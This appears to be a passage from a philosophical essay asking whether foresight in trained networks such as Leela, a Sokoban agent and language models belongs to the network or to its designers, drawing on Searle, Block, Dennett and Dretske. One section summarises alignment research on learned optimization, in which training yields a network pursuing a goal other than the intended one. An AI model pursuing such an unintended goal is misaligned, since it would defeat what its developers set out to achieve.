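| The path not taken (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Yes, statistically | Not tested | Two solutions present, comparison not tested |
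| Rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Yes | Yes, for the rhyme word | Not tested |
| "An" before "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Third move in Leela (Jenner and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in hard puzzles | Two lines affect the choice (Cruz) |
| Forgotten puzzles in Leela (Sandmann and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but other influences outweigh it | Not tested |
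| Routes in Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Examples of revised routes |

The Sokoban network comes closest to comparing plans, because it can drop a route that won't work and find another before the player moves. Bush and colleagues show that this happens but don't report how often, or what in the network's activity marks the first route as a failure.

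## The case for crediting the designer or the training process

The Sokoban network can find a route that nobody showed it, but only because training gave it weights that find routes. Some people think this settles whose foresight it is. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A trained network looks ahead because its weights make it do so.
2. The weights have their values because the training process, and the people who set it up, gave them those values.
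3. If a thing has an ability only because something else gave it that ability, the credit for what it does with the ability belongs to the giver.
4. So the credit for the network's foresight belongs to the training process or to the people behind it.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which looks false when we apply it to people. If a chess player learned everything she knows about sacrifices from a coach and finds a brilliant one ten years later, we credit her rather than the coach. Anyone who defends premise 3 has to explain why a manufactured thing is different from a pupil.

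The conclusion also needs more than premise 3. If a storm blows a tree across a stream and hikers use it as a bridge, the bridge is there because of the storm, but we don't credit the storm with engineering. A training process could likewise be responsible for a network's look-ahead without having any foresight itself. When a network is trained on recorded text, for instance, the later words are already in the record, so the process doesn't have to foresee them. The argument might therefore show that the foresight isn't the network's without showing that it belongs to anything else.

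The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block gave the best-known reasons for treating machines differently from pupils. Each described a system whose apparent intelligence comes from people.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way one thing can be about another. In *Minds and Machines*, an interview in Philosophy Now, Dennett mentions a map of Dublin, which is about how the streets are laid out. The map's intentionality is derived, because ink on paper is about Dublin only if people make it or use it as a map. A thought about Dublin doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it, so many philosophers hold that thoughts have original, or intrinsic, intentionality.

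Foresight depends on intentionality because the events a person foresees don't exist yet, and some never will. Allen (2001) points out in *Intentionality* that anyone can want to ride a unicorn, but nobody can ride one unless it exists. A chess player can prepare a rook move that never happens because the opponent declines the sacrifice. If the activity Leela stores on the square h4 is about a later rook move only because researchers interpret it that way, then the reference to the future comes from the researchers, just as a map's reference to Dublin comes from the people who read it.

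Searle (1980) thinks we do this with every computer program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the symbols he receives "stories" and "questions", and the ones he hands out "answers". If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

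The same argument applies to the search machine from the counters game. Someone who had never heard of the game could carry out its program with pencil and paper, manipulating marks that stand for piles and replies, and then hand over the mark for 2. He would have no idea that he had prepared for anything. Searle would conclude that the program doesn't give the machine any foresight either, since the machine has nothing that this person lacked.

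Some computer scientists answered that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But Searle assumed that no part of a person can understand something the person doesn't, and his opponents need not accept that.

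Searle also argues that we are tempted to credit machines with understanding because our tools extend our purposes. We find it natural, for example, to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He writes that any intentionality computers seem to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who ...".

Searle's reason for this doesn't depend on who made the machine, although the claim sounds like premise 3. He says that a man-made machine could obviously think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. His objection to computers is that running a program only means manipulating symbols by their shapes, and he would have to say the same about a program that came into existence by chance.

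Searle's argument is also a problem for crediting the training process. Gradient descent is also a program run by a computer, so on his view it understands no more than the network does. That leaves the people who set up the training, but they had no particular rook move in mind. If Searle is right, Leela has no foresight of its own, and its training can't supply any.

### Block's table of conversations

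In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that is similar to the table machine but much larger, and that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's remarks all make sense. To make the answers convincing, they might use the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

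The list would be absurdly long. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. But Block only needs the machine to be logically possible. He wants to refute the idea that being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. His machine can do this, but he thinks it is no cleverer than a toaster, and he credits whatever intelligence it seems to show to its programmers.

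If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible remarks that someone else thought of. Unlike the person on the other end of the radio, who has to hear the question first, Block's programmers finished their thinking before the conversation began.

He also tells the story of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are really playing each other. His moves may show great foresight, but all of it belongs to the grandmasters.

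Block rejects the objection that his argument would credit every machine's intelligence to its programmers, so these examples may support premise 3 less than they seem to. He expects people to build intelligent machines by giving them ways to learn and solve problems. In that case, "though we make the machine intelligent, the intelligence it exhibits is its own". He adds that our intelligence would be no less ours if we owed most of it to the skilful efforts of our parents.

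Block's examples support a narrower principle than premise 3. Someone else deserves credit for a response if they worked it out and the machine merely passes it on, but not just for making the machine.

### What a chess tablebase leaves to do

Chess programs use something like Block's list when only a few pieces are left. An endgame tablebase lists every possible arrangement of those pieces and the result of perfect play from each.

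A program builds the tablebase backwards. It starts by marking every checkmate as a loss for the player whose turn it is. Then it finds the positions from which a player can move into one of these losses, and marks them as wins. Next it finds the positions where every legal move leads to a win for the opponent, and marks them as losses. It repeats these two steps until it finds no more wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws.

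Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a8, and Black has only a king on g8. If it is Black's turn, this is checkmate. If the rook is on a1 instead and it is White's turn, White can give checkmate by moving it to a8, so the program marks the position as a win in one. Now put the black king on h8, with the rook on a1 and Black to move. The king's only legal move is to g8, which allows the checkmate, so the program marks the position as a loss for Black. One move earlier, the white king is on f6, with the other pieces in the same places and White to move. White can't give checkmate yet but can move the king to g6, so this position is a win in two.

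A chess program that uses a tablebase tries each legal move, looks up the position it leads to, and chooses a move that keeps the win. The program itself looks only one move ahead and gets the rest from the tablebase. Tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and in one of these positions the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate.

The entry "win in two" is information about the future, and it affects the choice of move. But the program that built the tablebase found that information, so that program seems to deserve nearly all the credit for the look-ahead. The programmers don't deserve credit in the way that the author of the pun in Block's machine does. They knew the rules of chess and a method for working backwards, but none of them had thought of the 549-move win.

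Under premise 3, the credit would go to the programmers anyway, because they gave the building program its abilities. But they got their own abilities from teachers, parents and evolution, so the same premise implies that the credit should go further back still. Under Block's principle, the credit goes back only as far as whatever actually worked out the move.

A trained network resembles a tablebase to the extent that something worked out its moves during training. A search program evaluated the positions Leela trained on, so when one of them comes up again, Leela may be reproducing the result. But the Sokoban network solved nearly all the new puzzles it was given, and nothing in its training had worked out solutions to those. If the training deserves credit for these solutions, it can't be for the reason Block gives for crediting his programmers.

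### Does Block's verdict depend on where the machine came from?

Block says that we need a partly "etiological" notion of intelligent behaviour, one that considers what causes the behaviour. The cause that matters to him is the machine's information processing, not its history. In a footnote, he imagines that his conversation machine came about through a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort".

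So Block's verdict on the machine depends on what happens at run time. The machine's history only determines whether there is someone else to credit, and there is no one if it arose by accident.

Suppose that a cosmic accident had produced the weights of the Sokoban network. It would still form routes, sometimes replace one that didn't work, and push the boxes accordingly. If foresight depends on run-time processing alone, the accidental network has as good a claim to it as the trained one. Block doesn't tell us how good that claim is. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits he can't say exactly what this richness is.

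Dennett objected to Block's argument at a conference in 1978. He proposed that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. Block answered that this proposal concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He was right about that, and the exchange suggests that his views and Dennett's were closer than they seemed.

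*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this is true of conversation, behaviour can't distinguish the table machine from the search machine in the counters game, because they make the same move in every position.

Block also describes a machine that contains a theory of your psychology and uses it to compute what you would say, but may still have no thoughts of its own. Block finds it "hardly obvious" that manipulating descriptions of someone's thinking is itself thinking. Someone who wants to credit the makers could say something similar about a language model that writes couplets. It learned from the work of poets who had the next rhyme in mind, and perhaps it only works out what a poet would write.

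Block concedes that he has only sketched this part of his argument. The comparison is also imperfect, because the imagined machine contains a theory of one particular person, and nobody gave the language model a theory of any poet. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a new couplet, perhaps no poet planned that rhyme. In the carrot example, the model itself represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line, and that representation affected the words that came before the rhyme. Still, someone who thinks simulated planning is never real planning won't find this convincing.

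### The coin detector and the survival robot

Dennett answers the argument from origins by accepting that machines have only derived intentionality and arguing that the same is true of people. By Allen's account, he already held the view about machines in 1969 and had added the one about people by 1987.

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) begins with a vending machine that is moved to Panama, where accepting a quarter becomes a mistake. Its coin detector goes into the same state, Q, for a quarter and for the local quarter-balboa, because the two coins have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material. A metal slug of the right kind also produces Q. The meaning of Q therefore depends on what the owners and users want the machine to do.

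Most people will accept this about a vending machine. Dennett's next example is a robot that has to survive by itself. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four hundred years. If you installed it in one place, it couldn't escape if that place became dangerous, so you decide to build a large robot that carries the capsule around, looks for energy and avoids danger.

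You can't give the robot exact instructions, because you don't know what the world will be like. Other robots may compete with yours for energy, and some may be worth cooperating with. Your robot will have to assess situations you never imagined, and make and revise plans while you are asleep. But it exists only to keep you alive, and its other goals serve that one. Someone who believes in original intentionality therefore has to say that the robot's plans, however sophisticated, get their meaning from you.

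The biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies as survival machines, which natural selection shaped to carry genes into the future. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are derived because it is a survival machine for you, ours are also derived, because we are survival machines for our genes. "Our own intentionality is exactly like that of the robot," he writes, though he still calls human intentionality real.

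Many philosophers ignored this argument or found it too radical to take seriously. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, says this astonished him, because the biology he relied on wasn't controversial. He says biologists disagree about how important it is that bodies serve the "interests" of genes, but not about whether they do. That is a fair defence of the biology, but one can accept every fact about genes and still doubt that natural selection designs a person in the sense that an engineer designs a robot.

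### What the reply establishes

Dennett's comparison is most effective against premise 3. If an outside origin were enough to deny someone credit for foresight, people would have no foresight of their own either, and hardly anyone believes that. So although training gave a network its look-ahead, the foresight could still be the network's own.

The objection that natural selection has no mind, and so no intentionality to pass on, doesn't help premise 3. If it is right, human purposes can't be derived from natural selection the way a map's meaning is derived from its makers. But gradient descent has no mind either. If purposes can begin in a creature shaped by a mindless process, they might also begin in a network shaped by one. If a mindless process can somehow pass purposes on, then people received theirs that way too, and we still count them as their own.

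This answer leaves out that people wanted the Sokoban network to push boxes onto targets and set its rewards accordingly, whereas nobody wanted natural selection to produce people. It is reasonable to say that the network's goal derives from theirs. But they didn't have its routes in mind, so it doesn't follow that the routes are theirs too. Similarly, you gave the survival robot the goal of keeping you alive, but if it moves the capsule because it expects a flood in 2300, you didn't foresee that flood.

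However, the reply doesn't show that every designed system owns its foresight, or even has any. The coin detector and the tablebase are designed too. If all purposes are derived, derivation can't explain why a person has foresight and a coin detector doesn't. Block would say the difference is that the person and the survival robot work out what to do when a new situation arises, while the tablebase reads out what another program has already computed.

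The reply also doesn't refute Searle, who never claimed that a thing's origin was the problem. He could accept that natural selection designed us and still insist that brains have causal powers that programs lack. If he is right, a robot that ran on a computer would have no real plans, no matter how well it protected you. Dennett would have to answer this with an argument about programs rather than origins.

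### Dennett on competence and comprehension in machines

Dennett often wrote about machines that do more than they understand. *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (Dennett, 1995) recalls a video of robots moving through a laboratory together. Their designer, Maja Mataric, remarked, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." The robots flocked without representing the flock. Dennett found the same thing throughout the research presented at that workshop, and later called it competence without comprehension.

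In the same essay, he warns the robot builders against concluding that representation is unnecessary. He thinks a system that accurately represents its own activities can become far more competent and comprehend more. If a robot kept its place in the flock because it represented where the flock was going, it would have a reason that Mataric's robots lacked.

Dennett also took part in the project that gave the essay its name. Cog was a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its builders hoped it would develop somewhat as a human infant does, showing curiosity, insight, fear and friendship, and eventually using language. Dennett expected such abilities to come from adding complexity step by step, as in evolution, without any special ingredient. He wrote that Cog would need both "discipline and initiative", a phrase he took from the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He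 thought the initiative would have to grow out of Cog's own curiosity, and the discipline would probably come from speaking and listening, to itself as well as to others.

Dennett didn't think Cog had got very far. Its camera eyes turned to follow people who entered the room, which unsettled even those who knew how it worked, but he said it stared back "mindlessly". He warned that people easily take eye contact as a sign that somebody is there.

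Dennett described the curiosity as Cog's even though its builders would have put it there. This fits his view that our own purposes are derived and still real. On that view, a competence that a machine learns can be the machine's own, though the essay doesn't discuss who should get the credit for what Cog learned. Whether the machine comprehends what it is doing is a separate question, and Dennett treats comprehension as a matter of degree.

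Dennett sets a higher standard for moral responsibility. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) argues that if IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had to manage a much wider range of activities, including moving around, it would have to monitor its own thinking for inefficient habits, oversights and dead ends. This would require beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, which Dennett calls higher-order intentionality. He considers it necessary for moral responsibility and sees little of it in Deep Blue.

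Dennett wrote both essays long before the networks in this debate existed. In the later *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he discussed deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He worried less about machines taking over than about people overestimating how much their new tools comprehend and giving them authority beyond their competence.

We can accept that worry and still credit a network with look-ahead. Leela represents a later rook move and uses it to choose a knight move, and Mataric's robots did nothing like this with their flock. But any foresight Leela has is about the pieces on the board. Nobody has shown that it represents anything about its own look-ahead, such as how reliable it is or when to distrust it.

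## Whether training is more like evolution or like individual learning

When Leela moves a knight because of information it has stored about a later rook move, we can still ask how that information came to control the knight move. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the answer to this sort of question decides whether a creature acts for reasons of its own. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can give an individual such reasons but natural selection can't. On his view, a network's look-ahead can be its own if training is like learning, but not if it is like evolution.

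### Why the thermostat opens the garage door

Dretske wanted to protect everyday explanations of behaviour from neuroscience. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a man called Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But a scientist may one day be able to trace every nerve impulse that made Fred's muscles contract, and his belief would then seem to have nothing left to explain.

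Dretske answers that the scientist and Fred are explaining different things. He treats behaviour as a process in which a state inside the body, C, causes a movement, M. The triggering cause sets the process off, while the structuring cause explains why C produces M and not some other movement. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

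Lockery and Stich describe a friend's garage door that suddenly opens on a warm day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. That explains what triggers the movement, but not why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the open door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps the friend did it as a joke.

In Dretske's theory, beliefs help to explain how a creature is wired. He says one state indicates another if the two reliably go together, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth. A state represents something only if it has the function of indicating it. The metal strip in a thermostat has this function because an engineer chose it for the way it bends with the temperature.

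In Dretske's main example, a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, several states in its brain indicate that the light is on, but none of them makes it press. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, one of those states starts to cause the pressing, though nobody wired it to do so. It gained this control because it indicated the light and the food depended on the light. For Dretske, the state now represents the light, and the rat has a simple kind of belief.

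The theory treats desires similarly. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske identifies a basic desire for food with the rat's tendency to form such links when food follows.

Now suppose that shorter days produce a state in a young squirrel that makes it bury nuts. This link helped the squirrel's ancestors survive, but the squirrel's genes built it, and they would have built the same link if winters had ended the year before the squirrel was born. What the state indicates played no part, during the squirrel's own life, in making the state cause the burying. Dretske concludes that the history of the species explains why there are squirrels with this wiring, but that this squirrel doesn't bury nuts for a reason of its own.

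### Does selection explain why this squirrel digs?

Dretske's treatment of instinct depends on a disputed claim about natural selection. Elliott Sober, whose distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* Dennett uses, argued that selection only removes variants and so can't explain why an individual has its traits. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, illustrates the argument with an example. An animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives the female a useful trait. Her brother dies young, but she survives and passes the trait to her daughter. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and would have it even if her uncle had survived.

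Sober also compared selection to a school class that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can, because she would have learned to read whether or not the school turned others away.

The philosopher Karen Neander accepts this for a single round of selection but not for cumulative selection, in which each round starts from what the last one left. Suppose an eye needs two mutations, each of which appears once in a million births, and a population has a million births per generation. If only one animal in each generation carries the first mutation, the second will join it about once in a million generations. If selection has spread the first mutation to the whole population, the two will come together about once per generation. Earlier deaths and births therefore affect which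 combinations ever arise.

Nanay contrasts this with crystals of clay that compete in a pool. The fastest-growing kind may take over, but its structure stays the same, so the competition doesn't explain the structure. He also considers whether Sober and Neander merely use the word "selection" differently. The philosopher David Hull defined selection as repeated cycles of copying and interaction with the environment. Copying includes mutation, so selection in Hull's sense helps explain new traits. But Nanay thinks the dispute is real, because both sides are asking only about the interaction, in which some animals die and others breed.

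Nanay uses the dispute against Dennett's claim that our intentionality is derived from natural selection. That claim requires selection to at least help explain our intentionality, as a programmer's design explains a computer's. If Sober is right that selection only removes variants, selection can't do this. Nanay objects that Dennett treats a very controversial claim as settled. He doesn't claim that Sober is right, and he cites his own work among the replies to Sober. He adds that even a successful explanation by selection wouldn't be enough, since something outside a thing can partly explain its ability without the ability being derived.

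Nanay also considers a second argument of Sober's, that selection acts on populations, while traits belong to individuals. Dennett can accept this argument, because he only needs to explain why people in general have intentionality. Dretske, however, needs selection not to explain why an individual squirrel is wired as it is. If it did, the squirrel's instinct would start to look like the rat's habit. So Neander's reply would help Dennett but weaken the contrast Dretske relies on between instinct and learning.

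### One set of weights

Sober's argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, whether or not he is right about squirrels. After the Sokoban network plays 20 moves, the training program adjusts its weights based on how those moves went, and the same network plays the next 20.

The network is more like a child who reads better because of her lessons than like the daughter in Nanay's example. Training changed its weights without eliminating any rival network. If those 20 moves had gone differently, the same network would now have different weights, whereas the daughter would have had the same genes even if her uncle had lived.

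The changes also come about differently. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, but gradient descent calculates which way to move. For a network with $n$ weights, a small step in a random direction changes the loss, on average, by only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

times as much as a gradient step of the same length. With a million weights, that is 0.0008, and half of the random steps make the loss worse.

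A toy version of the rat shows how this kind of training can recruit a state because of what it indicates. Suppose a small network decides whether to press a lever. Unit A is active exactly when a light is on, and unit B is active half the time, whatever the light is doing. Both have a weight of zero at first, so the network presses half the time. A press brings a reward of 1 if the light is on and −1 if it is off. With a step size of 0.1, a standard training rule changes the weight of each active unit after a press by

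$$0.1 \times \text{reward} \times (1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of pressing. At the start, each press in the light adds 0.05 to A's weight, and a press in the dark leaves it alone because A is inactive. B's weight goes up by 0.05 about as often as it goes down by 0.05. If the light is on half the time, A gains control of the lever and B doesn't, and the reason is that A indicates the light.

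This is very close to what Dretske describes. It also resembles what happens in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Lockery and Stich report an experiment in which researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. The slug then withdrew its gill more strongly in response to that neuron, but not in response to one they hadn't paired with the shock. Learning had strengthened a connection to the gill that already existed. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's theory can allow for this, since it requires only that one connection won out over others because of what it indicated. A network's connections also exist before training begins.

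Lockery and Stich distinguish two kinds of conditioning, which correspond quite well to the two main ways of training networks. In operant conditioning, the reward depends on what the animal does, as with the rat and the lever. The Sokoban network's rewards depend on its moves in the same way. In classical conditioning, the reinforcement arrives whatever the animal does, as when Pavlov's dog got its meat after the bell. Similarly, a language model training on recorded text is given the same next word whatever it predicted. Lockery and Stich think Dretske's explanation works for both kinds, so by his standard, training on text could count as learning too.

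| | Natural selection | A rat's conditioning | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each variant is in a population | Connections in one brain | One set of weights |
| How a change arises | Random mutation | The rat's own experience of rewards | Calculation from the error |
| What carries the change forward | Offspring | The same animal | The same set of weights |
| What makes the change | Births and deaths | Mechanisms in the brain | A program outside the network |
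| Does the individual change in use? | Its genes stay the same | Yes | Its weights usually stay the same |

### A teacher outside the skull

The table's last two rows weaken the comparison with individual learning. In the sea slug, a neuron that responds to the tail shock strengthens the connection, so the mechanism that produces the learning is part of the animal. The program that calculates a network's error and changes its weights is separate from the network, and developers deploy the network without it.

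This matters for Dretske's theory because the theory identifies a basic desire with a tendency to form links. The rat has that tendency, but a trained network with fixed weights doesn't. We could say that the learner was the network together with its training program, and that people now use only the network. The Sokoban network's critic is a partial exception because it is part of the network, but it doesn't change any weights by itself.

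Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, draws a related condition from Dretske's theory, that any living system with meaningful internal states must be able to learn. The argument begins with bacteria that swim toward magnetic north, which takes them down into deeper water with less oxygen. Someone can lure a bacterium up to the surface with a nearby magnet. The bacterium's detector has then made a mistake if its function is to find water with little oxygen, but not if its function is to find magnetic north.

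An animal that learns can come to avoid the same danger in response to a new smell or sound, so the cues it responds to may change while the danger stays the same. Dretske takes this as a reason to say that the animal represents the danger and not just the cues. A network could meet this condition during training. Its weights no longer change at run time, although a language model can still pick up a new pattern from its prompt. But people keep the beliefs they have learned when an injury stops them from forming new memories, so a later loss of the ability to learn probably shouldn't cancel what a network gained earlier.

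### How alignment researchers use evolution

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long argued about whether training resembles evolution, because they want to predict what trained systems will be like. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, yet it produced people who plan for many other things. Training might likewise produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal other than low loss.

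Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a similar argument that human evolution gives reason to expect sudden leaps in AI ability. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, but people did most of their learning within their own lifetimes. For most of our history, much of what they learned was lost when they died. Pope argues that human abilities grew so suddenly because culture let each generation keep more of what the last one had learned. Gradient descent has no similar loss to overcome, because it directly changes the weights that hold what the network has learned.

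Pope's comparison to individual learning fits the mechanics of training better than the evolution analogy does. The evolution analogy is still useful in one respect, because a newborn rat has a brain that evolution prepared for learning, while a network starts with more or less random weights. Training has to supply much of what the rat inherits, apart from what developers build into the network's design.

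The analogy in Hubinger and colleagues' paper works only if people really do plan for goals other than reproductive fitness, so it doesn't support the idea that a product of evolution has no foresight of its own. Dretske could agree that people plan this way, because they also learn during their lives. His theory would be easier to apply to a network if there were an equally clear division between what the network inherited and what it learned.

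### Training as a source of functions

Other philosophers treat learning and evolution more equally than Dretske does. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan holds that belief, desire and the other categories of everyday psychology are biological functions, fixed by evolutionary history and not by what a creature is now disposed to do. On this view, a history of selection gives an inner state its meaning, so an inherited mechanism isn't at a disadvantage compared with a learned one.

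*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2017) extends this approach to things that don't reproduce. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it, or the thing that has it, to be copied or kept when others in the same population were not. For example, if a developing brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others because of what they do, the surviving connections have functions. The theory covers much of learning, but it requires a population. Gradient descent has no population of networks, and although it strengthens some connections and weakens others, it doesn't discard any. Someone could still treat the connections as competitors, since they jointly lower the loss. Dretske's condition is easier to meet, since unit A gained control of the lever because of what it indicated, whether or not it had rivals.

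Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply such theories to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They ask how a model's internal states could be about the world when the model has received only text. On their account, the states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them that function. They argue that language models can meet both conditions. Training on human feedback is an especially clear case, because people may reward an answer for being true and not only for resembling other text.

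Patrick Butlin addresses foresight more directly in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023). He argues that systems trained by trial and error can be agents in a minimal sense. Those that also use a model of their surroundings to search forward through possible actions have a form of agency that one may reasonably call acting for reasons. This second form therefore depends on what a system does when it chooses as well as on its training. The search machine in the counters game would meet the requirement for forward search but has no history of learning. The Sokoban network learned by trial and error and seems to do something like that search.

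### When one state has many uses

Even if training counts as learning, Dretske's theory may not fit look-ahead well. Ludwig objects that a belief doesn't produce one fixed kind of behaviour. If you believe someone has insulted you, you may return the insult, hit them, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Dretske explains why a state causes the movement it became linked to during learning, so his explanation no longer applies if the state later causes a different movement.

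In the Sokoban network, this is the normal case. A marked route may lead to a push left in one puzzle and a step up in another, and the network can use such routes in puzzles it has never seen. Dretske could say that training gave the state a general role in choosing moves rather than a link to one particular move. Ludwig considers this reply but doubts that simple reinforcement could produce such a role, because a reinforcer strengthens whatever state is present, regardless of what that state is about. But gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, including those that determine how one state combines with others. The interventions on Sokoban routes suggest that gradient descent can produce such a role, since a change to a few squares led the network to a new route across the board.

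Lockery and Stich raise a different problem. Birds that have eaten a foul-tasting monarch butterfly learn to avoid monarchs, and they also avoid the viceroy, a harmless lookalike. The state that makes them turn away correlates with monarchs, with foul-tasting monarchs alone, and with monarchs and viceroys together. Dretske's theory implies that it represents foul-tasting monarchs, because only their bad taste trained the birds to turn away.

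Lockery and Stich find this odd, because a rat that gets food for only some of its presses surely learns about the light in general, not just about the flashes that led to food. But if the bird's state represents everything that sets it off, it represents viceroys too, and the bird never makes a mistake. They conclude that Dretske has described something useful for explaining animal behaviour but much cruder than a human belief. Someone who calls Leela's look-ahead learned faces the same difficulty, because the training record may not show whether a state stands for a later rook move or for an arrangement of pieces that makes such a move strong.

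### The copy that never trained

Developers usually train one set of weights, then copy it to many computers, where each copy serves different users. A new copy has never itself been trained. On a strict reading of Dretske, its wiring has the same kind of explanation as the squirrel's instinct, because events before the copy existed account for all of that wiring.

Ludwig's objection to Dretske bears directly on this question. Suppose you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes. You would still explain what they did by their reasons, and if that person were you, you would be even less willing to give up those explanations. Dretske's theory rules them out, because a five-minute-old person has no history of learning. Ludwig takes our willingness to keep them as a sign that when we ask why someone did something, we aren't asking about their distant past.

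A defender of Dretske could accept the odd result that the five-minute-old person only seems to act for reasons. There is a better defence for copies of a network. While a large model is being trained, many computers typically hold the same weights. Each works through different examples, and the training program combines their results into one change for all of them. Errors on one computer therefore alter the weights on every other. No single machine did the learning, so it makes more sense to regard the weights as the learner. On this view, the Monday copy continues what the training began, much as you continue the life of the person who learned to read.

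This defence runs into difficulty when two copies run at once. If one beats the other at chess, they are the same learner but seem to have made different choices. We may have to say that the ability belongs to the set of weights and that each choice belongs to a particular run. We rarely have to separate the two in animals, because nobody can copy a rat together with everything it has learned.

Millikan's theory accommodates copies more easily because it ties an item's function to what earlier items of its kind did. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even before it first beats, because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped to produce more hearts like them. A copied mechanism in a network could have a function in the same way.

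Some training does select among variants. Developers may train ten networks from different random starting points and keep the one that plays best. Sober's argument applies here, because the other nine have no effect on the winner's weights. Its own training explains why it plays well, and the choice explains why people use this network rather than another. Developers can also repeatedly copy the better networks over the worse ones, make small changes and continue training. Neander's reply is then relevant, because what earlier rounds remove affects what later rounds can produce. Such a network's look-ahead comes partly from a process like evolution and partly from one like learning, and there may be no clean way to separate their contributions.

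### Dennett's answer to Dretske

In *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) and *Do-It-Yourself Understanding* (1992), Dennett replies to Dretske that it makes no difference in principle whether a system earned its design or was given it. Any of several processes could bring a creature's inner workings into line with what they mean. In his 1993 reply to Ringen and Bennett, Dennett cites the first paper in support of a similar point. He agrees with Bennett that evolution or learning can justify predictions about how an animal or artefact will act in new situations. He attributes the apparent differences between explanations in biology and psychology largely to the enormous difference in time scale.

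Dennett had already compared learning to evolution in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (1989), an essay on neural networks. An engineer designing from the top down first decides which jobs need doing and then builds a part for each, which takes foresight. Dennett contrasts this with bottom-up design, in which a process finds uses for whatever parts happen to be available. Natural selection works this way, and he thought we shouldn't be surprised to find that learning does too.

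The same essay describes a kind of regularity that falls between the orbit of a planet, which follows no instructions, and the behaviour of someone who consults a rule. A system that designs itself may settle on a wise rule without representing it anywhere, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. This describes the rule machine in the counters game rather well, if we suppose that training produced the machine.

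Dennett also warns against looking for one part that carries each meaning. A network may have a unit that is active whenever the subject is dogs, but still recognise dogs almost as well without it. Disabling units that seem to mean nothing may stop the network from working. Dretske's theory is easiest to apply when we can identify a state C that training recruited, as researchers can with a neuron in the sea slug. They have found some surprisingly specific parts in Leela, such as the attention head that connects the third move to the first, but many other abilities may be spread too widely for Dretske's question to have a clear answer.

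If an engineer printed out the weights of the trained Sokoban network and typed them into a new machine, both machines would find the same routes. Dretske would have to say that only the trained one pushes a box for reasons of its own, unless the new machine counts as a continuation of it. Dennett would say that the machines differ only in their history, which gives neither a better grasp of the puzzle.

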